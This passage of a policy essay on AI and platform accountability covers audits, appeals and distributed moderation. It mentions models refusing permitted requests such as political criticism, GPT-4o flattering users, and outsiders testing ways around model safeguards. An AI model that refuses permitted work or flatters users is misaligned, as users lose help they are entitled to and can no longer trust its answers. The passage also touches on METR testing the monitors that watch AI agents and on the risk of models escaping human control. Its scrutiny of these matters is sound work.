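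Outside reviewers can disagree with a developer's account of its own risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risks were low, but thought the company's models had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, and expected the company to update the public version. METR has also tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor AI agents inside their companies.

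Access to private documents helped with the August report. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the real figure was higher. The two versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

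Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the talk of auditing is premature. Financial auditors check standard claims by settled methods, but AI companies make few structured claims about risk that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to disclose more of their evidence so that a wider group can work out what the standards should be. Brundage and colleagues argue that much of this evidence has to stay confidential and takes expertise to interpret. The disagreement matters less for ordinary faults, such as transcripts nobody has read or a rule that lets a chatbot flirt with children, because an auditor can find these without knowing how to measure the risk of AI takeover.

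### Who pays the auditor, and who edits the report

An auditor who criticises a client may lose next year's contract, and a company with several auditors to choose from can hire the most lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and companies to use standard terms so that they cannot shop around. They also want people who move between a developer and an auditor to wait before starting the new job, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Finally, they propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

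Companies can influence an assessment without paying for it. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their METR review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Still, an evaluator who knows about a veto may write more cautiously from the start, and readers would probably never hear of a suppressed review.

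Anthropic used its powers more extensively in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. METR said much of the missing evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust its judgement on the points where experts might disagree.

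Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. These are good reasons to want an auditor with legal powers, but they do not show that METR's findings were wrong. Anthropic is also unlikely to have welcomed METR's view of its early warning threshold.

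### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires every online platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire and pay for an independent auditor each year. For each legal duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. The company must then publicly explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

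Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responds to the company's second audit, by the accounting firm EY, which covered June 2024 to May 2025. EY checked 352 obligations across Google Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping and gave 21 negative opinions. Google had already dealt with 18 of them when it replied. All five services failed, because one negative opinion makes the overall verdict on a service negative. Google reasonably complains that this is misleading, since a missing summary of one policy affects the verdict as much as a serious failure.

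One of the negative opinions concerned trusted flaggers, organisations that national authorities recognise as experts in spotting illegal content. Platforms must deal with their reports first and without undue delay. EY tested ten such reports to YouTube and found that it had handled three too slowly. YouTube replied that in March 2025, during the audit period, it had improved its guidance and its procedure for passing reports to the right staff. EY therefore set no deadline for a fix, but it did not test the new procedure, so the audit could not show whether the changes had worked.

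EY usually gave a negative opinion if it found or projected an error rate above 5 per cent. Three late reports out of ten are strong evidence of a rate above that threshold, since at a true rate of 5 per cent only about one sample in a hundred would contain at least three. But a sample of ten is too small to detect a moderate problem reliably. If YouTube had mishandled one report in ten, there would have been a 35 per cent chance of finding no errors in the sample.

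### Public records that should match

Outsiders can also check a platform by comparing what it publishes in different places. The records that platforms send to the EU's public database should match the totals in their twice-yearly reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for the second half of 2025, when the eight platforms in their study sent the database 630 million records. The totals below are for actions the platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms and conditions.

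| Platform | Decisions in the EU database | Decisions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | 172 million |
| TikTok | 169 million | 259 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 20 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30 million |
| X | None | 21 million |

The gaps do not prove that anyone was hiding decisions. Snapchat attributes 1.76 million decisions to reports from the public in the database but counts fewer than 3,000 in its own report, so it may have classified the same decisions in two ways. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X prepare its two sets of figures. But a researcher who relied on the database would miss nearly all of YouTube's ordinary moderation and could draw false conclusions about which platforms remove the most.

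Some records are hard to believe. X reported that it made almost all its decisions without automation and on the day the user posted the content, and that nearly all the content was synthetic media. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Half of X's records also arrived more than 30 days after the decision, though the law requires platforms to submit them without undue delay.

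Public data can show whether a company has acted on an audit. YouTube's auditor, EY, recommended that it report figures by official EU language, and Google replied that it would consider this "to the extent necessary". Months after EY pointed out the gap, YouTube's first report in the EU's new format gave accuracy by country rather than by language.

### Audit duties for AI developers

AI developers have no comparable system yet. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require them to undergo independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York require developers to publish information but don't require anyone else to check it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the change to the audits under the Digital Services Act.

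The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check their compliance. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure on the auditor, though the hope of being hired again could still influence the audit.

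Auditors will be entitled to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make them read it on the premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, with any redactions needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The state's attorney general can also ask for the report, but the developer may redact it for the same reasons, so regulators could find the evidence as hard to judge as METR's readers did.

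Only the attorney general can enforce the act, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The published report may therefore put more pressure on developers than the fine.

According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also made a voluntary pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company can therefore meet the pledge by working only with evaluators, whose work may be quite different from a formal audit.

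### Testing the rule or only compliance with it

Most of these audits check whether a company does what it has promised, which would have been little help with "shaheed". An auditor who compared Meta's decisions with its guidance would have found reviewers following it, and might even have criticised a reviewer who left up the complaint about a road. The Illinois audit has the same limitation. It checks whether a developer has written and followed a framework covering certain topics, but the developer chooses the framework's thresholds.

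The act's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the audit further. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, serious crimes by AI or loss of control. A model that flatters vulnerable users or refuses to criticise some governments would normally fall outside this definition.

Digital Services Act audits come closer to examining the rules themselves. Large platforms must assess how their terms and moderation affect fundamental rights, with attention to regional and linguistic differences, and an auditor checks the assessment. In principle, this could prompt someone to ask whether a global rule makes sense in Arabic. But EY's recommendations to Google on this duty were largely about paperwork, such as recording the reasons for each risk score in enough detail for an auditor to repeat the scoring. An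 auditor who repeats the scoring with the company's own method will probably repeat the company's mistakes.

A company can also end up setting the standard for its own legal duty. The act does not define "undue delay". When EY checked YouTube's handling of reports about illegal hate speech, it measured the delay against YouTube's internal benchmark. A benchmark that allowed more time could have given YouTube a better audit result, unless EY rejected it as unreasonable.

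The plan in *Frontier AI Auditing* is broader. Auditors would look at addiction and self-harm as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and could choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. An audit with that scope could have caught GPT-4o's flattery. But auditors would still compare a company with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice, and best practice is a poor guide where the whole industry has the same blind spot. To recognise that a clear, lawful and common rule is wrong, auditors would need another standard, such as human rights law, and help from the people the rule affects. For instance, an audit team that includes Igala speakers could write its own test requests instead of checking the developer's translations.

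### A few auditors with one standard

Auditing may itself become concentrated, because few organisations have the necessary expertise. If all the large developers hire auditors at once, they may choose from the same few. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot assessments of frontier risks.

Suppose five developers' systems share a fault, and any one auditor has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. If all five developers use the same auditor and method, there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody finds it. If each uses a different auditor and the auditors' mistakes are independent, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent, provided that whoever finds the fault makes it public. Real auditors' mistakes would overlap, so the benefit would be smaller.

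An auditor that works for several companies has an advantage because it can compare them. It may notice that one developer reads transcripts that another ignores, which an auditor with a single client might never learn. Common standards are also useful, because without them developers could choose whichever auditor asked the fewest questions, and readers could not compare audit results.

Standardised tests are the main problem. If every auditor runs the same list, developers will prepare for that list, and auditors at every company will miss any harm that isn't on it. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process but would let auditors choose their methods and widen their scope when they find something unexpected. Regulators could go further by making companies change auditors every few years, or by having a second auditor examine part of the same evidence with different tests. Anthropic's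 evaluators, METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, provide some variety, though Anthropic selected all three.

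## Does a right of appeal correct the rule or only the single decision?

A successful appeal normally restores one post or account, and a company can grant thousands of appeals without changing the rule that led to them. Appeals can still bring up cases that no auditor would have thought to sample, because the affected person chooses which decision is examined.

### Three routes for users

A user in the EU who disagrees with a moderation decision can complain to the platform, which must review the complaint promptly. Its reviewers normally work from the same guidance as the person or software that made the original decision. They can correct a careless reading of that guidance, but a reviewer who followed Meta's old guidance on "shaheed" would have upheld a removal made under it.

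Article 21 of the Digital Services Act also lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine such bodies. They charge users little or nothing, and the platform pays all the fees if the user wins. They must decide within 90 days, or 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech regulator CTU's page *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. Platforms have to engage with them in good faith but don't have to carry out their decisions. Users can also go to court at any time, though few will sue over a post.

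Meta's Oversight Board takes cases from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and its decision on a particular post binds Meta. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and how Meta enforces them. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026) commits the company to answering each recommendation publicly within 60 days, but Meta can reject the recommendation.

| Route | Who decides | Does the decision bind the platform? | Can it address the rule? |
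|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal | The platform | The platform carries out its own decision | Not normally |
| Out-of-court body | A certified independent body | No | Rarely, since it mostly checks whether the platform followed the law or its own rules |
| Oversight Board | Outside experts whom Meta funds | Yes for individual posts, no for recommendations | Yes, by recommendation |

### What the overturn rates measure

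According to the European Commission, users in the EU had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems by February 2026, and platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them, or about 30 per cent. Out-of-court bodies handle far fewer cases. One of the busiest, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its *Transparency Report* records more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them within its remit, and more than 10,200 decisions.

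In 72 per cent of those decisions, the platform never sent Appeals Centre Europe the disputed content. When that happens, the Centre decides for the user by default, without finding that the platform was wrong. It reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59 per cent of them.

People choose which decisions to contest, so this figure does not mean that platforms get 59 per cent of their decisions wrong. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions, each affecting a different person, and gets 2 per cent wrong. If 5 per cent of the 20,000 people it treated wrongly file a dispute, and 0.07 per cent of the other 980,000 do, there will be 1,000 justified disputes and about 690 unjustified ones. The reviewing body would overturn 59 per cent of the disputed decisions, although the platform's error rate was 2 per cent. A much worse platform whose users rarely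 complain could have the same overturn rate.

Organised campaigns also affect the figure. Three civil society groups that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content, and it overturned 68 per cent of the platforms' decisions in those cases. If the groups brought exactly 1,000, the rate for everyone else was about 54 per cent. Platforms affect the figure too, because they decide which content to send. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but had reviewed content in fewer than 150 by the end of March. It overturned 35 per cent of the suspensions it reviewed, but that rate is weak evidence about the thousands it could not review.

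Platforms sometimes told Appeals Centre Europe that they could not find the content, or sent only the user's profile text. A default decision might therefore have changed nothing for the people Meta wrongly banned in 2025.

Default decisions can make an overturn rate look higher than it is. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded proceedings. Where it carried out a substantive legal review, the figure was 72.1 per cent. The paper also reports that TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90 per cent of cases, and Meta in around 13 per cent. Users got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7 per cent against Meta.

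Some of the people who compiled these figures work for User Rights, which has a reason to portray platforms as uncooperative, but that motive would not explain such a large gap between two companies. Users of both platforms had the same legal right, but its practical value depended mostly on which platform they used.

Individual appeals are best at correcting mistakes in how a sound rule was applied. In December 2025, for example, a Czech photographer contested Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe decided for the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March.

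### The systems critique

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Evelyn Douek (2022) argues that lawmakers have put too much faith in such appeals, because correcting individual errors cannot govern a system this large and changeable. The most important choices come earlier, when a company designs its software and decides which mistakes to tolerate.

If a classifier wrongly removes 50,000 harmless posts a day and 2 per cent of the affected users appeal, 49,000 posts stay down even if the platform restores every contested one, and nobody has to check whether the classifier's threshold is too low. Users also cannot appeal against decisions that the platform never disclosed, such as showing a post to fewer people. Douek calls procedures that look like accountability but change little "process theater". She proposes that companies publish annual moderation plans and compliance reports and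 submit to audits, with a government agency enforcing these duties.

The legal scholar Kate Klonick (2023) replied in the same journal's online forum with *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*. She accepts that individual decisions are a poor guide to what needs to change across a platform, and that appeals often give users too little help, too late. But she denies that scholars had overlooked this. Her 2018 study of platforms had described most moderation as automatic screening, and she thinks Douek built a "standard picture" of the field by quoting selectively from eight works.

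Klonick's more important objection is that individual cases are part of the system, so a regulator that wants to understand the system still needs to know what happens to particular people. Weakening their rights would not improve upstream decisions. She also doubts that plans and audits would avoid being criticised as theatre. Research on factories has found that workers who are watched more closely can get better at hiding what they do, and companies might react similarly to more reporting duties. Finally, she thinks it is dangerous to let a government agency enforce an undefined standard of "quality" over people's speech.

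The two agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests, since both think appeals are inadequate by themselves. They disagree about whether appeals distract from systemic reform or contribute to it. The answer depends on whether anyone uses the cases to find and fix a common cause.

### Do appeals reveal patterns?

Some disputes that reached Appeals Centre Europe point to common causes. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants, LGBTQI+ people and religious minorities, nearly all of them in Slovak. Automated filters had missed the posts or the platforms had never assessed them. In 84 per cent of the cases it could review, Appeals Centre Europe found that the post broke the platform's own rules on hate speech. Platforms had therefore left up many clear violations even after someone had reported them. The figure doesn't measure how much hate speech in Slovak goes unnoticed,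 because digiQ presumably chose clear examples.

Disputes can also suggest whether a platform removes too much or too little. Under rules on restricted goods, such as drugs and weapons, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65 of the 100 removals it reviewed and none of the 19 decisions to leave a post up. Both samples are small and self-selected, but the contrast suggests that platforms remove too much under these rules. A platform could test this with little effort by checking a random sample of its removals.

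An appeal can draw attention to a type of mistake that the company's accuracy checks have missed, and a random sample can then measure how common it is. Douek's criticism applies to a company that receives appeals but never takes the sample.

Eder and colleagues argue that platforms could use out-of-court decisions to adjust classifiers, retrain reviewers and clarify policies, but they give no example of a platform that has done so. Hughes (2026) writes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the decisions in the three campaign groups' cases confirmed patterns the groups had already raised with the platforms. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe and has an interest in showing its value, but he acknowledges that most of the posts are still online. Of more than 1,000 decisions in the groups' cases, Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

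Regulators may have more success. In the spring of 2026, Appeals Centre Europe sent the groups' cases to the European Board for Digital Services for a report on the systemic risks of large platforms. The Digital Services Act lists following the decisions of such appeals bodies as one way for a platform to reduce these risks. A regulator could therefore treat many ignored decisions as evidence that a platform is neglecting a legal duty, even though the decisions are not binding. It is too early to tell whether any regulator will do so.

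This route still concerns enforcement more than rule-setting. Appeals Centre Europe's basic task is to decide whether a platform followed its own policies. It considers human rights when it interprets exceptions to those policies, but it leaves general comments on policy out of its decisions. If a thousand users appealed against a clear but mistaken rule and lost, their cases would be recorded as correct decisions.

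### How many of the Oversight Board's recommendations has Meta adopted?

The Oversight Board can criticise the rule itself. It has made more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members. The Board hears too few cases to help most users directly, so its value depends on whether its recommendations change what happens to everyone else.

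People often say that Meta has adopted about three-quarters of these recommendations, but the published counts include different things.

| Who counted | What the count includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, annual report for 2024 | Implemented, in progress, or work Meta says it already does | 74% of 317 |
| Oversight Board, in an article on AI content | Implemented in full or in part | 75% |
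| Meta, for the period to the end of 2025 | Meta has committed to implementing them or to exploring whether it can | 80% of 326 |

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives the 74 per cent figure, and the Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* gives the 75 per cent figure. The percentages are nearly the same although the second description is stricter, so some recommendations in the second count may also be unfinished. Meta's figure is the loosest, because a company can explore an idea and then drop it. The Board has complained that a few recommendations remained under a "feasibility assessment" for more than two years.

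The appendix to Meta's progress report for the second half of 2025 sorts 89 recommendations by type and status. Meta had completed 21 of them.

| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term or no further updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 |

Meta had completed half of the recommendations on transparency but only 14 per cent of those on policy, the kind most likely to correct a mistaken rule. The appendix probably leaves out recommendations that Meta finished or rejected earlier, so these shares do not cover the Board's whole record. Policy changes may also take longer because changing one rule can affect many others. Still, a recommendation that is "in progress" does not help users whose posts Meta removes in the meantime.

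Some of the completed changes affect many people. After the Board asked Meta to tell users when a government had prompted a removal, the company made its notices more specific. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that Meta now notifies users in nearly all cases where it restricts content for breaking local law. This systemic reform began with an individual case, about a post on the imprisonment of the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan, so it supports Klonick's side of the argument.

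In June 2026, Meta's Oversight Board published its first ruling on account bans, which concerned users permanently banned for targeting public figures. The Board asked Meta for more consistency, more transparency and a fair appeals process, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). By then, Meta's users had been complaining about wrongful bans for at least a year.

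Completed recommendations are also a poor measure of whether moderation has improved. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* quotes the Board as admitting that it did not always have the impact it hoped for. Jan Penfrat, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, says in the same article that Meta's moderation has worsened since the Board began. Both could be right if Meta accepted dozens of modest changes but made larger ones, such as its general loosening of moderation in January 2025, without asking the Board.

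Meta also controls the Board's funding. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (April 2026) relayed a report that the company had told Board members it might stop funding them after 2028. Social Media Today reported that Meta later allocated $13 million to keep the Board running through at least 2028. Nothing suggests that the Board softened a decision to secure this money, but its members know that Meta will decide on any further funding.

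### Why an AI refusal is harder to contest

A platform that removes a post usually has a record of the rule it applied, because a reviewer or classifier labelled the post. An AI model that refuses a request because of its training may leave no such record. The user rarely learns which rule led to the refusal, or whether any rule did.

A model's explanation for a refusal is little help. In the Oversight Board's test of requests for political criticism, Llama 4 Maverick often replied only that it could not help. Eight of the ten models sometimes responded that they couldn't produce material targeting particular leaders, but at other times they produced it.

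The Board wants developers to notify users clearly when a law, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. Meta now gives a similar notice when a government prompts a removal.

Such a notice would be easiest to provide when a separate classifier blocks a request, because the developer's software can record which classifier acted. If the refusal comes from the model's training, a notice written by the model would be another unreliable explanation. A developer could instead have a person or a separate system compare the refusal with the published specification and report whether any rule required it. If none did, the refusal is probably a training fault and worth reporting. Users could not verify this check if the developer had no public specification.

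Detailed notices could also help someone seeking instructions for a weapon learn which wording triggers a filter and avoid it. Developers could reasonably give a general notice for the most dangerous subjects and a specific one for political criticism or medical questions, where an explanation helps users more than it helps attackers.

People who are not users may also need a remedy. If a chatbot falsely accuses a builder of fraud, the builder may have no account and no conversation to appeal. Carozza and Nossel argue that when a company removes false or harmful content after a fair process, its chatbots must not generate the same content again. This is harder than restoring a post, because the correction has to work for every user, however they phrase the question.

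### Reporting a flaw instead of appealing a refusal

An appeal against a single refusal by an AI model is often not worth the trouble. A user can rephrase the question in seconds or try another model, while Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to decide a dispute. A useful complaint would describe a class of cases, as a software bug report does. A user might report that a model refuses questions about a common medicine in Hausa but answers them in English, and include enough examples for the developer to reproduce the problem.

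Outsiders often find such faults by testing a model, but trying to get around its safeguards can break the terms of service. Testers may then lose their accounts or worry about a lawsuit. Software companies have long dealt with a similar problem by inviting outsiders to report security flaws and promising not to sue those who follow certain rules. The tester normally reports the flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it and publishes afterwards.

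AI developers could make the same promise, often called a safe harbour, to people who test safety rules in good faith. It would need to protect testers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits, since a tester without access can't check whether a repair worked. It should also cover reports of needless refusals, because a programme limited to dangerous answers would push a developer only towards stricter rules. Different companies' models often share weaknesses, so a report to one developer would be more useful if the others received it too.

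A safe harbour could attract people who call themselves researchers to excuse misuse, but its terms can exclude anyone who harms other people or publishes working instructions for a weapon. It is harder to solve the problem that the developer would still judge the report. A tester can prove that a model breaks its specification, but a developer that likes the existing rule can close a complaint about the rule itself as "intended behaviour". A deadline for a public answer, like the one Meta has for the Board's recommendations, would at least make the refusal public.

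### An oversight board for AI

Yoshino and Lemos want independent bodies to hear specific cases at AI companies and publish reasoned opinions on whether the company has kept to its stated values. Some decisions would bind the company and others would be advisory, but it would have to respond publicly to both. The company could not withdraw the bodies' funding. Members would come from around the world, serve fixed terms and lose their seats only for cause. They would judge the company by a standard it could not change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law.

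They find Anthropic's present arrangements inadequate by these criteria. The company has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board. But the trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders keep some power to override it. Claude users also cannot ask the trust to rule on a refusal.

The Oversight Board's open letter *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) made the case for independent oversight directly to AI developers in October. The Board has an interest in the matter, since it has long wanted to work with companies other than Meta. Meta had so far declined to move forward with that plan, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. The Board also falls short of its members' own proposal, because Meta can end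 its funding.

Slow rulings are a serious difficulty. Yoshino and Lemos argue that legislation is too slow for AI, but the Oversight Board took over thirteen months to advise on one Arabic word. An AI developer might replace a model several times in that period. A ruling would stay relevant for longer if it concerned the wording of the specification, or required every new model to pass a test based on the original complaint. A binding order to answer one question would achieve little, since the same model might refuse another user who phrased the question differently.

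Cost is a smaller obstacle for the largest developers than for their competitors. Thirteen million dollars is little to Meta but could be a heavy burden for a start-up. Several companies could share the cost of one body, which could then compare their rules. But if that body misunderstood a problem, all of them might make the same mistake.

Any free complaint procedure also invites abuse. A political campaign could send thousands of identical complaints to make a model friendlier to its side, leaving reviewers less time for people without an organisation behind them. The Digital Services Act provides some protection by letting platforms refuse to engage over a dispute that an out-of-court body has already resolved. AKOS's *Out of court dispute resolution bodies*, a page by Slovenia's regulator, explains that losing users may also have to reimburse the platform if they clearly acted in bad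 faith.

A large number of complaints can be legitimate. In March 2026 a non-profit called Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. By the time it reported, Appeals Centre Europe had reviewed 20 of them and found against Meta in all 20. An AI complaints body could handle a large number of similar complaints in much the same way, by grouping them and examining a random sample, so that the result would depend on what the complaints showed rather than how many people sent them.

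## Does spreading rule-setting over more people work better?

Audits and appeals leave the same people writing the rules. Under distributed rule-setting, communities or individual users write their own rules, or members of the public help write the company's. With more people involved, there is a better chance that one of them knows a word has a second meaning or that a rule will hurt a small group. But people who work separately can still make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

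### Communities that write their own rules

Reddit consists of many thousands of forums, known as subreddits. Volunteer moderators write and enforce the rules of each one, and Reddit's staff enforce a shorter set of rules across the whole site. Mastodon spreads rule-setting further. It is free software that anyone can use to run a small social network on their own server, and people on different servers can follow each other. Each server's owner decides what members may post and which other servers to block, and nobody can delete a post from every server.

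In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits. They trained a classifier on each subreddit's removals and checked whether the classifiers for other subreddits would have removed the same comments. Some norms, such as those against racist and homophobic abuse, held almost everywhere. Others held only within groups of similar subreddits or in a single subreddit. For example, a science forum may remove jokes that most other forums would allow.

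Communities therefore seem to share some core rules and differ on the rest. A central rule against racist abuse changes little for most of them, while a central rule on jokes would suit very few. Some of this agreement may result from central requirements. Reddit's site-wide rules bind every subreddit, and Mastodon's official directory lists only servers that promise to moderate actively against racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia.

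Community rules also reproduce the problem of centralised rules on a smaller scale. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) point out in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* that a community still applies one definition of acceptable content to all its members. Someone who dislikes a subreddit's rules can join another, but Reddit can overrule both subreddits. Jain and colleagues adopt Fishkin's principle that people need several sources of authority as well as several paths, and Mastodon comes closer to meeting it than Reddit does.

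The independence of Mastodon's servers is a disadvantage when a harm takes special tools to find. For *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (2023), David Thiel and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory scanned about 325,000 public posts from popular Mastodon servers over two days. They found 112 matches with known images of child sexual abuse, the first within about five minutes. Their software recognised only images that someone had already identified, so it may have missed others.

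The abuse images on Mastodon servers were mainly a failure of enforcement. Such images are illegal almost everywhere, so the servers' owners hardly needed a better rule against them. They needed software to detect the images and a way to report them, which few volunteers can build. A large company with both can still miss such images, and the observatory also found dozens of known ones on Twitter that year. The Mastodon study did not scan a centralised platform in the same way, so it cannot show which kind of service had the worse problem.

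In 2024 IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, began offering Mastodon servers a shared service for matching images against lists of known abuse material. It closed the service in 2025 for lack of money. James Grimmelmann had argued in Jotwell that it would be wasteful for every service to keep its own database of these images, and that most therefore rely on the one maintained by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Independent communities handle this harm better when they share a central list.

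### Filters that users choose

Bluesky enforces a basic set of rules and, since 2024, has let anyone run a labelling service on top of them. Users subscribe to the labellers they trust and decide whether to hide posts with a given label, see a warning first or ignore the label. A group of Igbo speakers could label slurs that Bluesky's own staff do not recognise. The group's mistakes would affect only subscribers, who could unsubscribe without losing their accounts or friends.

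Rashed and Jahanbakhsh observe that even here most people choose between presets, because somebody else has defined the categories and thresholds. Their browser extension, DIY-MOD, lets each user write the rule by describing in ordinary language what they want to avoid. It then alters the matching part of a post and leaves the rest. For instance, a man recovering from binge-eating disorder wanted to see his friends at dinner but not the food. The extension can blur the plates or repaint them in an impressionist style.

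Rashed and Jahanbakhsh first interviewed twelve people with phobias, trauma or painful recent experiences. One woman had just had a miscarriage and dreaded pregnancy announcements, which no platform could reasonably ban. No central policy team could have anticipated every such case. In their later user studies, participants felt safer and more in control, and could visit communities they had previously avoided, which is good evidence that personal filters meet a need. But people can feel safer with a filter that still makes frequent mistakes, and the researchers had recruited their interviewees for unusually strong sensitivities.

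DIY-MOD lets thousands of people write rules, but general-purpose AI models interpret them all, so users with different filters could still encounter the same error.

A personal filter cannot prevent harm that reaches its user through other people. If someone hides threats against herself, the people who might act on them can still see them. A false rumour about a vaccine can likewise affect the neighbours of a person who has filtered it out. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh assume that platforms must still remove clearly illegal material for everyone, and they propose personal filters only for lawful content. For that content, much depends on the default settings, because many people never change them.

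### How Community Notes looks for agreement

On X, users decide jointly whether a misleading post needs a note with more context. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. At first, a note needed a simple majority. In March 2022, the platform replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, which looks for support from people who usually disagree. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) studies this change.

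Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main formula. It predicts the rating that a particular person will give a particular note:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. In the formula, μ is the average rating, iᵤ is the rater's general generosity, and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, by the note's viewpoint, fₙ. The software calculates these numbers from past ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. To appear under a post, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must meet some other conditions.

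Suppose the first two terms add up to 0.5 for every rater, and half the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and half have −1. If only the +1 raters find a note helpful, viewpoint explains all the ratings, so fₙ is 0.5, iₙ is 0, and X does not show the note. Another hundred supporters from the same side would win a majority vote but would not change this result. If both halves find the note helpful, viewpoint explains none of the ratings and iₙ rises towards 0.5.

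A note's score, iₙ, rises slowly because X's method treats each new note as if it already had about nine ratings that showed no helpfulness. The note in the example would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. If raters liked it slightly more, so that iₙ would approach 0.6 as ratings accumulated, it would need only 18. This stops a few friends from pushing a note through, but it also holds back good notes that few people see.

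### How accurate, fast and complete the notes are

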